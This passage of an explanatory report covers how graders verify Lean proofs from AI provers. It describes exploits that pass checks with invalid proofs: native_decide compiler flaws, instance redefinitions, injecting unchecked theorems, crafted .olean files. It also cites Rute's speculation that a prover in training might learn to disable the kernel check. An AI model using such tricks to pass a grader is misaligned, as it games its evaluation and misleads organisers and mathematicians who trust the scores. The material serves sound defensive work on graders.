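These two names were the same for every computation, so the list did not show which computation a proof relied on. In *Heads up*, Breitner (2026) announced a new scheme, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.0 (2026-03-27)* (2026) lists among the release's highlights. The tactic now runs the computation itself and declares an axiom for that one result. For `by_native`, the list would contain a name such as `by_native._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which a user can click in the editor to reach the tactic that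 added it. The kernel no longer needs to call compiled code, and Lean's developers removed the old machinery in version 4.35.0.

### Why external checkers cannot repeat the computation

An external checker receives the procedure's definition but not its compiled code. To confirm the axiom behind `by_native`, it would have to either reduce the procedure, which is the slow computation the proof's author wanted to avoid, or use its own efficient evaluator. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, warned in *Type theory of lean 4* (Cheval, 2022) that building such an evaluator would be a lot of work for a checker's author.

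Carneiro found a further obstacle when he considered supporting native evaluation in lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean. Lean separately derives the compiled code and the kernel's version of a definition from an earlier version, which it doesn't store. In *idea* (Meiburg, 2025), he added that the compiler can apply `csimp` substitutions that the compiled result doesn't record. An .olean file therefore lacks the information needed to show that the code agrees with the definition.

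The older lean4checker failed on native proofs because it replayed declarations without compiling them. Morrison considered this the right outcome, while Carneiro thought the tool should have accepted such proofs and reported the axiom. Lean 4.29.0 brought practice closer to Carneiro's view, since the result of a native computation is now an ordinary axiom and a checker can verify the rest of the proof. The drawback is that a grader that replays declarations but never inspects axioms will probably now pass native proofs that the older tool would have rejected.

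### The case for allowing it

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, pointed out in Cheval's thread that mathematicians already accept computations nobody has verified. His example was the proof of the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Hundreds of pages of difficult mathematics cover the large numbers, but for numbers below about 10^30, he said, the proof relies on special-purpose code that perhaps ran only once. Ulrik Buchholtz replied that a native computation in Lean should be many orders of magnitude more trustworthy than that code. Carneiro also favoured native evaluation for proofs with a large computational part, such as the original proof of the four-colour theorem, as long as the authors are open about what they trust.

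In everyday use, the tactic `bv_decide` depends on native evaluation. It proves statements about fixed-width binary numbers by translating them into a problem in true-or-false variables, called a SAT problem, and passing this to an external solver. The solver returns a certificate, which a checker written in Lean verifies. Users don't have to trust the solver, as Morrison wrote in a draft explanation for them, but they do have to trust the compiled checker.

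Carneiro suggested in *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) that the kernel could handle the small cases. Böving answered that practical problems produce circuits with hundreds to millions of nodes, and that special treatment for small ones would help perhaps 0.1% of users. Carneiro replied that this share couldn't be calculated from Mathlib, which didn't use the tactic. They were talking about different users. Böving meant research and industrial projects, and his argument is strong for these because SAT certificates can run to gigabytes.

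Native evaluation can also run functions that the logic can't evaluate. For example, `mixHash`, which Böving discussed in *How to prove theorem about hashes/string/metaprogramming?* (Kiriha, 2026), is an external function with no definition that the kernel can unfold, so `native_decide` is the only way to prove anything about its output. In 2022, a user called Mac defended `native_decide` for quick proofs about such code.

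GasStationManager argues more broadly that anyone who wants guarantees about a running program has to trust the compiler anyway. This is true of the program but doesn't justify the same trust in a proof. A compiler bug in one string function doesn't affect a program that never uses the function. But if the logic accepts a wrong result from that function, a prover can derive any theorem from it, including theorems that have nothing to do with strings. Carneiro also observed that people can write programs in Lean without `native_decide` and verify them on the assumption that the compiler is correct.

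### The case against

De Moura wrote in 2022 that he "deeply" regretted adding the feature. He had meant it for users who already accept large and imperfect trusted tools, as many people in software verification do, and not for formalised mathematics, but those users never adopted it. He was comfortable with GMP in the kernel because it is heavily tested, has a clear specification and could be swapped for another library. The Lean compiler, by contrast, was new, far more complex and had no alternative implementation. He feared that someone would prove an important result in Lean and the proof would turn out to depend on a compiler bug. He also thought that malicious contributors could use such bugs to slip invalid proofs into a large shared library.

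Carneiro disagreed that the feature was a mistake, and he thought fear of the compiler itself was somewhat paranoid. He worried more about the replacement functions added with `implemented_by`. Someone could audit the compiler once, but any library or submission can add a replacement, and each one acts as an axiom. In 2025 he said this made the old axiom "pretty much useless" as a measure of trust, except when it was absent.

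When Niels Voss asked whether even the replacements in Lean's core library were consistent, Carneiro said they definitely weren't. His example was input and output. Lean's logical model lets a function reuse an old value for the state of the outside world, while the real code continues from the current state.

Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide`. In *Linter for native_decide*, Rothgang (2025) noticed that the library's automated checks didn't enforce this rule and wrote a check that would. Buzzard also bans the tactic from his Fermat project, but he admitted that the promise was easy to make because the proof is conceptual and he couldn't see where the tactic would help.

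The Equational Theories project, which works out which algebraic laws imply which others, had more reason to want fast computation. *Checks for correctness* (Rute, 2025) counted 10,657 implications that the project proves explicitly in Lean and 586,925 that it refutes. Shreyas Srinivas, a member of the project, opposed native evaluation there because the proofs would not pass lean4checker, and he preferred fixing the code to turning off the checker. He later recalled that a theorem meant to tie all the results together had used `native_decide`, but the project left it unfinished.

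### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents an invalid proof far shorter than Anthropic's. A screenshot shows it in Lean 4.33.1 with blue check marks. The proof depends on a flaw in Lean's low-level function for extracting part of a string. According to the function's definition, a one-byte slice taken at an extremely large position is empty, but the compiled code returned the entire string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, native evaluation proved that it wasn't, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction.

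The false proof works only with native evaluation. Without it, the flaw could still make a program return the wrong text or misuse memory, but the wrong answer would never become part of a proof. As Trail of Bits stressed, the kernel had no soundness bug.

Printing the axioms reveals the problem, though the check marks don't. The list contained `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1` in addition to the three standard axioms. A grader with the usual allowlist would have rejected the file, and so would Comparator if the organiser had permitted only the standard axioms. If the organiser had also permitted the native axiom, running more kernels would not have helped, because every kernel accepts a permitted axiom without proof.

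Lean's developers had a fix for the memory error about 90 minutes after the report and merged it about 90 minutes after that. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes the error as a "use after free": the code used memory it had already released. The mismatch between definition and code took five days to repair. Every stable version up to 4.33.1 has the flaw, so a grader that runs one of these versions and permits native evaluation is still vulnerable.

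Trail of Bits came across the flaw while testing a new code review skill with GPT-5.6. This weakens the defence that such mismatches are obscure, since an AI prover could find one too.

### Ways to keep some of the speed

Alex Meiburg wanted a version of `native_decide` that mathematicians might accept. It would fail whenever the compiled code used an `implemented_by` or `extern` function. Eric Wieser replied that this would prevent Lean from adding natural numbers. When Meiburg offered to allow `extern`, Wieser pointed out that people could use it to imitate `implemented_by`. Carneiro suggested that Lean should instead list the replacements each native proof relies on, so that users could approve the familiar ones. The compiler would have to record them as it worked, because nobody can recover them afterwards.

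Approving particular tactics is easier. The Lean Language Reference describes native evaluation inside honest tactics such as `bv_decide` as generally trustworthy, because the additional trusted code is fixed and vetted. Axiom follows this approach in its AXLE service, where `verify_proof` rejects `bv_decide` by default, but users of Lean 4.29.0 or later can permit the axioms that the tactic generates without permitting any others.

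When a submission is untrusted, it is hard to establish that `bv_decide` produced the axiom. Carneiro showed in 2025 that a file could redefine the tactic, use it to prove a contradiction, and hide the evidence from every inspection he could think of. The per-computation axioms partly address this, since each axiom now states the trusted result. But a submitter can fake the axiom's name, so Carneiro's main objection still applies. If an axiom is acceptable only because a certain tactic made it, the grader has to trust the whole process in which the tactic ran. A grader could rerun the stated computation in a clean copy of Lean. The dedicated axiom should make this easier, but the grader would still be trusting the compiler.

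A proof that the kernel can check is better for small computations. GasStationManager built an agent on Claude Code that takes one use of `native_decide` at a time and looks for an ordinary proof of the same goal. He tried it on Aristotle's solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a few of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions, and it eventually succeeded on all of them. These were favourable cases, since AI provers seem to use the tactic mostly for small base cases, but a grader of competition mathematics is likely to meet the same kind.

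A short certificate can sometimes replace a long search. To show that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, a prover can search for factors outside Lean and submit only the answer, 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. The kernel then checks only one multiplication. Many statements have no short certificate. Böving warned that if a SAT certificate fills gigabytes, a step-by-step record of checking it will be just as unmanageable for the kernel.

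Faster evaluation that the kernel can check would reduce the need for native code. Jason Rute proposed a tactic for common calculations and kernel improvements formally verified in lean4lean. The verification matters because, according to Carneiro, additions to the kernel's built-in operations had already introduced two soundness bugs. Mirek Olšák preferred to make native evaluation trustworthy by verifying the compiler. Voss had guessed that this might take tens of millions of dollars' worth of labour. Böving said that the developers didn't want to repair proofs every time they changed the compiler, and that a separate, trusted engine for computation was more realistic.

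Until such an engine exists, a benchmark can report native proofs separately. Its main score would count only proofs from the standard axioms, and a second figure would add those that also rely on native evaluation. Carneiro proposed something similar for Mathlib in 2022, a ban with a possible exception for a clearly marked folder. The main score would lose little in competition mathematics, where provers can often replace the native step, but in hardware and software verification, excluding `bv_decide` could leave out much of the work the benchmark is meant to measure. The second figure should still cover only approved computations that the organiser has rerun, because a general exemption for `native_decide` would admit the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on any version of Lean with the string flaw.

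## Checking that the submission proves the theorem that was set

A submission can contain a complete proof from the three standard axioms and still prove the wrong theorem. The submitted theorem may differ from the one in the challenge file, the organiser's trusted file that states the task. A program can detect this by comparing the two files. The challenge file may also misstate the informal problem, and no program can rule that out, because the informal problem is written only in ordinary language.

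### The same text with another meaning

Rute's proposal for a better Lean checker opens with a theorem that reads `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean accepts a one-step proof of it because an earlier line in the file declares a local instance. An instance tells Lean which function a symbol such as `+` stands for on a given type. The library's instance for natural numbers makes `+` mean addition, but Rute's makes it mean multiplication. The elaborator therefore translates the theorem into the claim that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, so the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

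The file builds, replay with lean4checker succeeds and the axiom list is clean, so the usual checks all pass. Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`, because it displays whatever addition function the instance supplies as `+` and hides the instance. Niels Voss pointed out in the same thread that logicians call the missing property Pollack consistency. Roughly, a proof assistant has it if every statement it prints keeps its meaning when typed back in.

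Besides using local instances, a file can do this by redefining familiar notation. Rute also mentions files that change the `theorem` command itself.

### What the program has to compare

Suppose the challenge file contains a definition and a theorem about it:

```
def Good (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0

theorem double_good (n : Nat) : Good (n + n) := by sorry
```

The submission repeats these lines with a proof in place of `sorry`, and makes one other change. It might put an extra pair of parentheses around `n + n`, which is harmless. It might declare an instance that makes `+` always return 0. Or it might redefine `Good` so that every number is good. A grader that compares the two versions of the theorem gets these results:

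| What the grader compares | Extra parentheses | `+` redefined | `Good` redefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text of the theorem | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| Statement as Lean prints it | Accepted | Missed | Missed |
| Syntax tree of the theorem | False alarm | Missed | Missed |
| Elaborated statement | Accepted | Caught | Missed |
| Elaborated statement and every definition behind it | Accepted | Caught | Caught |

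Lean parses each command before elaborating it, so the syntax tree for `n + n` is the same whatever `+` stands for. Checking syntax trees takes little compute, and the developers of the AI prover LongCat used such checks to screen submissions. But to rely on them, a grader would need a complete list of the commands that can affect a later statement, and Lean lets users define new commands.

The elaborated statement includes the name of the instance, so a changed instance shows up there. But it refers to `Good` only by name, and the name is the same in both files. The program therefore has to compare the two definitions of `Good`, then everything they mention, and so on until it finds nothing new. Comparator works this way. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, it verifies that all declarations used in the challenge's statements are the same in the submission. The submitter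 can still add lemmas and definitions for the proof, as long as the statement doesn't depend on them.

Without a challenge file, a grader has nothing to compare the submission with. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven use misleading definitions or types, and these three passed every kernel check, including one by the external checker nanoda. Sonny concludes that only reading the statement and its definitions catches them. This is true when a file arrives on its own, but if an organiser had written down the intended statement first, a full comparison with it should have rejected all three automatically.

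### Correct proofs that fail the comparison

Comparing declarations exactly can also reject honest submissions. *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?* (Patel, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat, gives the example of a solution by Claude Code that had reordered some of the problem file and added lemmas. Rute warned that all the available tools sometimes reject a proof over an extremely minor difference in syntax. Eric Wieser replied that even identical syntax could fail. Lean generates small auxiliary declarations as it elaborates a file and reuses them where it can, so if a submission adds a lemma above the theorem, the same statement may refer to an auxiliary declaration with a different name.

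A looser test is whether the two statements are definitionally equal, meaning that the kernel can reduce them to the same expression by unfolding definitions and computing. For example, `2 + 2 = 4` and `4 = 4` are definitionally equal. If both statements use the organiser's definitions, a submitter can't pass this test with an easier theorem, because the kernel accepts a proof of either statement as a proof of the other. The test also rejects Rute's trick, because the submitted statement reduces to `0 = 0` and the organiser's to `1 = 0`. Axiom's `verify_proof` tool uses this test by default, and users can switch to an exact comparison.

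Mario Carneiro noted in Rute's thread that Lean isn't good at working with two environments when neither extends the other, as when a challenge and a submission each define the theorem. An organiser can get around this by generating a short file that imports the submission, restates the challenge theorem and cites the submitted theorem as its proof. The kernel then checks whether the two statements are definitionally equal. The organiser can use Comparator to compare the restated theorem with the challenge, which is still necessary because the submission's instances and notation could affect the restatement too.

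False rejections seem uncommon in practice. Patel ran SafeVerify on the output of three coding agents in December 2025. Of 371 solutions that compiled without `sorry`, 332 passed. He attributed most of the 39 failures to native evaluation and a few to added axioms, so few, if any, were likely to be mismatches over trivial details. A grader should still save each rejected file with the reason, so that someone can review a rejection that looks wrong.

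Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof are harder to handle. The challenge file leaves a definition open for the answer, and the program has to skip that definition's body when it compares the files. The submitter's definition therefore affects what the theorem means, although GasStationManager didn't see this setup as an obstacle, since the definition's type stays the same. If the task is to find the largest number with some property, a submitter could define the answer as "the largest number with that property", leaving almost nothing to prove. Someone has to decide what counts as an explicit answer. The alternative is to put the answer in the statement, but this gives the prover an easier task than the students who sat the competition had. In a Putnam problem that Patel quotes, for example, the theorem already contains the answer, 17,711.

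### When the organiser's statement is wrong

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated the Goldbach conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In his version, for every even n ≥ 6, there are odd primes p and q such that p + q − n = 0. With ordinary subtraction, this would be the conjecture without the case n = 4. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and p = q = 3 works for every n in the statement.

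Comparator Live, an online version of Comparator, reported that all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof. Karazoupis then tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and its sum was correct only for 6. The kernels had all checked the same weak statement, so their agreement was no evidence about Goldbach's conjecture.

Slips of this kind are common in benchmarks. The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covered 13 benchmark variants and produced 4,833 warnings, most of them about arithmetic conventions. Division by zero, which Lean defines to be zero, accounted for 1,518 warnings, and subtraction of natural numbers for 796. Another 540 concerned functions such as square roots and logarithms outside their usual domain, and 538 concerned integer division, which discards the remainder.

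One problem in the benchmark FormalMath shows how such a convention can make a true statement false. It defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b. Every member of M also belongs to N. For example, 2 is in both because 1² + 1 = 2 and 1 − 4 + 5 = 2. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so it computes 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5 instead of 2. No other value of b gives 2 either, so the formal N lacks a member of M and no prover can prove the stated answer.

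A warning doesn't always mean an error. For each subtraction a − b, the checker tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b is no larger than a, and gives a warning if it can't. The researchers labelled 55 of the warnings for ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them to be real problems. The 398 mechanically certified findings are much more certain. They include 79 counterexamples, 55 of them in the full version of FormalMath.

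### Impossible problems and easy ones

The audit's test of 20 corrected problems showed that impossible statements had lowered the scores of two small provers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger prover might have gained more from the corrections.

Omissions from the formal statement tend to raise the score. One exercise in the paper is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup in which the order of every element is a power of p.) The Lean version omits the requirement that p be prime, so a prover can choose p = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity and is always normal. In miniF2F, several versions of a 1983 olympiad problem require only a proof of the inequality, although contestants also had to determine when the two sides are equal. Harmonic's version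 includes both parts.

These errors push a score in opposite directions and can partly cancel, so a plausible total is no evidence that a benchmark's statements are sound. The errors also make comparisons between provers unreliable, since one prover may be better at finding the easy reading of a faulty statement while another is better at proving the correct ones.

Formal statements of open problems can also be wrong. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, and volunteers have been stating them in Lean. Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved the formal version of Problem 124 without human help, but that version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that nobody noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Comparator would have passed the proof because it proved the theorem in the file. A leaderboard that counted solved Erdős problems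 would have had to withdraw the point once someone read the statement.

### Finding the faults before the provers do

The Erdős case suggests an easy precaution for organisers, which is to run strong provers on the statements before release and read any that have surprisingly short proofs. It also helps to have the provers try to disprove each statement and derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues automate a simple version of this by trying small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10.

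They also advise organisers to turn off a Lean feature called auto-implicit. When a statement uses an undeclared name, this feature can add it as a hidden variable, so a typo becomes part of the theorem and the file still compiles.

Language models can compare a formal statement with the original problem, but the models in the audit raised many false alarms. Across 552 judgments about 92 problems, the most accurate setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. It was worst at detecting translations that misrepresented the problem rather than left something out. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. A model with these error rates is useful for choosing which statements a person should read first.

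*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No method can therefore work for every text, but a person can still check a particular statement. It also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't match the proof in OpenAI's written paper. This matters to anyone who wants to trust the written argument, but much less for a score, because if the formal statement is correct, the Lean proof establishes it regardless of the written argument.

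### Lean code attached to a paper

In a benchmark, the organiser at least decides in advance which statement counts. When an AI developer publishes a paper with its own Lean code, readers have to find the statement and judge it themselves. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask first. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces the list, which in short is:

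1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Software can handle most of the last three. To show why the first needs a reader, Buzzard wrote a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false. His version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. It fails because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, and nobody could prove the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because its proof will compile without proving the intended theorem.

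Buzzard applied his first question to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026, which presented an unreleased model's results on open problems. Four days after its publication, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

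By November, Buzzard had reported that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, or 13%, did not state the paper's main theorem in Lean. His example is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this corollary impressive, but it is not the full conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

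None of this means that the 38 papers are wrong or that OpenAI misled anyone. Buzzard stresses that the company never claimed the code covered the main theorems, and he suspects that it published before some formalisations were complete. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". But it would be a mistake to count every paper with Lean code as a verified result, and Comparator would not catch that mistake. For example, the Lean file for the Lech paper is in a folder of Comparator challenges, but a pass would confirm only the corollary, not the conjecture.

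Reading the statement can itself be a large job, because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions that research mathematics needs. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list.

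He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because a missing group would be a counterexample and the theorem would be unprovable. But it doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, since a list that admits too many groups makes the theorem easier to prove. Someone therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines of definitions, though not the proof.

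## Rechecking a proof outside the program that built it

Comparing statements and listing axioms works only if the record used for these checks is accurate. While Lean compiles a submission, that record is the environment. The submitter's metaprograms run in the same process and can change it.

*PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (Limperg, 2023) includes a short metaprogram that puts a theorem into Lean's environment without sending it to the kernel. The theorem states `False`, a proposition that has no proof. Lean treats everything in the environment as already checked by the kernel, so later theorems could cite this one and prove anything. Kevin Buzzard printed the axioms of a theorem that cited it, and the list was empty. Mario Carneiro said that the `--trust=0` option, whose name suggests a stricter check, does nothing in Lean 4.

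Carneiro had known about the problem for some time and saw it as part of Lean 4's design. Lean 3 let users change the environment only through a fixed interface, but in Lean 4 the environment is ordinary Lean data that any Lean code can construct. Eric Wieser noted that this is useful for saving an environment and loading it again without rechecking it all. He also pointed out that the problem could affect honest authors, because a badly written tool might add declarations without sending them to the kernel.

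Arthur Adjedj wanted Lean to expose only the route that passes through the kernel, but Adam Topaz disagreed because he valued the control Lean 4 gives its users. Closing the other routes would not have been enough because, as Joachim Breitner observed, code that can read and write files could in theory replace the kernel with a tampered one.

A file can also use a debugging option to switch off the kernel's check. In *FRO's new verifier* (2025), Jason Rute described how an AI prover might learn to do this. During training, the prover gets feedback that a proof satisfied the tactics but failed in the kernel, so it disables the kernel's check and the proof goes through. He thought this might happen too rarely for anyone to notice.

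A clean compile, like anything else the compiling process reports, is therefore weak evidence about an untrusted file. The same limitation applies to `verify_proof`, the AXLE tool with the strict axiom allowlist. For speed, it relies on the Lean environment to behave correctly, and Axiom concedes that "a sufficiently creative adversary" could use metaprogramming to make an invalid proof look valid. The company doesn't expect to change this and refers users with untrusted code to slower checkers that run proofs in isolation.

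Carneiro's remedy was to treat a proof assistant as a "proof compiler" that turns source text into a low-level proof, which a small program in a separate process then checks. In the same 2023 thread, Leonardo de Moura set out a plan to do this in stages, starting with a small program to recheck .olean files, then a reader for a plain export format, and then independently written checkers.

### lean4checker replays the stored file

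Kim Morrison had a prototype of the first program within a day, and it became lean4checker. It runs after the build, in a new process, and doesn't run the submission's metaprograms. For each file it does the following:

1. It loads the environment that the file's imports provide.
2. It reads the declarations that the file stored and sends them to the kernel one by one.
3. It reports an error if the kernel rejects any of them.

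In Limperg's example, the stored "proof" did not have the type `False`, so the kernel rejected it. The prototype also caught another trick from the thread, because the kernel found a reference to a theorem it had not yet accepted.

Rechecking inductive types takes an extra step. The author of an inductive type lists the ways to build its values, called constructors, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers. The kernel works out a recursor from the constructors, which is the rule that permits proof by induction on the type. Someone could use a false recursor stored in a file to prove false theorems. According to Lean's documentation, the replay function has the kernel process the type's definition again instead of sending the kernel the stored constructors and recursors. It then checks that the stored versions are identical to the new ones.

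By default, lean4checker replays only the file it is given and, like SafeVerify, accepts the imports as they are. The `--fresh` option replays the imports too, starting from an empty environment, but it runs on a single thread and can be much slower.

The *lean4checker* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, states that the tool is "not an external verifier", because it uses Lean's own kernel. The tool also has no information about what the organiser asked for, and it accepts a `sorry`.

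It is mainly used as a routine check on ordinary projects. Lean's developers recommend running it automatically on each change, both to deter simple attacks and to catch bugs in how Lean tracks declarations, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel. Since Lean 4.28.0, the tool has been included with Lean as `leanchecker`.

### SafeVerify adds a target

SafeVerify is one of the programs that rejected DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof. GasStationManager built it mostly from lean4checker's code. It replays two .olean files, the submission and a target that states the task, and compares the results. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, everything in the target must appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type. A definition must also have the same body, unless the target left it unfinished. The submission may depend only on the three standard axioms.

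The exception for unfinished definitions is wider than it looks. Suppose the target contains these lines:

```
def f (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry
def g (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1
```

The organiser wants the submitter to supply `f` and leave `g` alone. But `g` calls `f`, so it also depends on `sorry`, and SafeVerify lets the submission replace its body as well. If the theorem is about `g`, the submitter can make it much easier. SafeVerify's documentation suggests passing the function in as an argument:

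```
def g (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1
```

Now `g` is complete in its own right, and its body has to match.

SafeVerify also bans unsafe definitions, which Lean allows to break the rules of its type system. It originally banned partial definitions too. Lean doesn't require these functions to terminate, so an endless loop can have the right type. That matters in SafeVerify's original setting, programming tasks with proofs of correctness, because a program that never returns doesn't solve the task. In a pure mathematics benchmark, the ban would mostly reject honest submissions, since people write tactics with partial functions. GasStationManager made the ban optional in January 2026.

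Some things are hard to detect from an .olean file. SafeVerify doesn't check for the replacement attributes `implemented_by` and `extern`, and it can't detect whether the submission altered files during compilation. Its documentation advises organisers to scan the source text for such attributes and to compile in a sandbox.

GasStationManager keeps versions of the program for Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0, 4.15.0 and 4.20.0, so that anyone can check the published proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Seed Prover, Kimina-Prover and Trinity in the version of Lean each system used.

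### Why an .olean file is a dangerous thing to open

lean4checker and SafeVerify both load the submission's .olean file into their own memory. Because the file mirrors Lean's data in memory, it contains pointers, which are addresses that tell the program where to find the next piece of data. Lean follows them without checking where they lead. This makes imports fast, and it is harmless when Lean wrote the file.

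A submission's code could write the file instead. An attacker might craft a file that takes control of the program that loads it and makes it print "accept". Files can also be damaged by accident. Before Lean 4.34.0, a full disk could leave behind a truncated .olean file without any error, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

In January 2026, Hanson reported in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* that a false proof built on a malformed number passed lean4checker and SafeVerify but not Comparator.

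Comparator was safe because it never loads the submission's .olean file into its own process. A separate program, the exporter, reads the file and writes its declarations as text, one JSON record per line. Comparator then builds new data from that text. Numbers are written as digits, and reading digits back always gives a well-formed number, so the malformed number cannot reach Comparator.

The exporter still has to open the dangerous file, which might be crafted to take over the exporter. But Henrik Böving, who wrote Comparator, pointed out that a hijacked exporter can only send Comparator different text. That text would still have to contain a kernel-accepted proof of the organiser's theorem. Exporting doesn't protect against faults in the kernel itself, such as some of the soundness bugs fixed in Lean 4.33.0.

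GasStationManager thought the malformed number was partly the kernel's fault. If the kernel handles natural numbers with special code, he argued, that code should be robust. Böving called the numbers a red herring. The kernel assumes that Lean's ordinary constructors built every object it receives, and he expected people could break this assumption in many other ways, probably in Rocq's kernel as well. The only consistent defence he saw was not to load .olean files at all.

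Böving's view is the better guide for a grader. Extra checks in the kernel would slow Lean down for everyone, and each would catch only the kind of bad data that somebody had anticipated.

GasStationManager had always meant SafeVerify to reject the kind of unsafe definition that this proof used, but it checked for them after the replay, which leaves them out. Within six hours of the report, he moved the check before the replay. This closed the gap Hanson had found, but SafeVerify still loads the file.

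### Comparator, step by step

Böving built Comparator at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, with advice from the organisers of the AI Mathematical Olympiad competitions. He assumes that the challenge file is completely trustworthy and that the submission, which Comparator calls the solution, is "arbitrarily evil".

Take the challenge from the previous section, which defines `Good` and asks for a proof of `double_good`. The organiser saves it as `Challenge.lean`. The submitter sends this as `Solution.lean`:

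```
def Good (n : Nat) : Prop := n % 2 = 0

theorem double_good (n : Nat) : Good (n + n) := by
  unfold Good
  omega
```

The organiser also writes a configuration file:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["double_good"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

Comparator checks only the theorems listed in `theorem_names`, so there is no guarantee about a theorem that the organiser forgets to list, even if it is in the challenge file. The `permitted_axioms` field lists the axioms a proof may use, and it should never include `sorryAx`. Setting `enable_nanoda` to true adds a second, independently written kernel.

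According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the program then works through these steps:

1. It builds `Challenge.lean` in a sandbox, which limits what the code can touch.
2. It runs the exporter on the resulting .olean file, in a separate sandboxed process.
3. It builds and exports `Solution.lean` in the same way.
4. It compares every declaration that the statement of `double_good` uses, directly or indirectly, in the two exports. Here these include `Good`, the remainder operation and addition.
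5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution's declarations through Lean's kernel, and then through nanoda if the organiser has enabled it.

Step 4 also covers some declarations that the statement may not mention. The kernel's built-in shortcuts, such as the one for arithmetic, are correct only if the basic definitions behind them are the usual ones. In October 2025, Joseph Myers asked about a solution that included an altered version of Lean's most basic library file. Böving replied that Comparator would catch this wherever the challenge used the altered part, but conceded that a change elsewhere could get through. According to the current documentation, Comparator always compares the definitions that the kernel treats specially.

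Step 6 runs in Comparator's own process. According to the documentation, this apparent departure from the rest of the design is acceptable because the worst outcome is that the kernel accepts a bad proof, which it would also accept in a separate process. By this point, the kernel is also working on data that Comparator built from text.

If all the steps succeed, Comparator guarantees three things about each listed theorem:

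- It has the same statement as in the challenge.
- It uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones.
- Lean's kernel accepts it.

When the submitter must also supply a definition, the organiser lists it under `definition_names`. Only listed definitions may change, which avoids SafeVerify's problem with `g`. Comparator checks the name, the type and a few technical properties of each listed definition, but not whether its content is a sensible answer. For example, a solver asked whether the Riemann hypothesis is true could answer with the hypothesis itself instead of `True` or `False`. The documentation therefore requires a further check of every answer supplied as a definition, possibly by a person.

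### What Comparator assumes

Besides a trustworthy challenge file and kernels that don't all share a bug, the guarantees depend on several practical conditions, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* lists:

- The project's build configuration and its dependencies are trustworthy.
- The build starts from a clean state, with no files left over from an earlier one.
- The sandbox is available, which requires Linux, and Comparator isn't running as a privileged user.

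- The submission doesn't exploit an unknown flaw in the machine's other software or its hardware.

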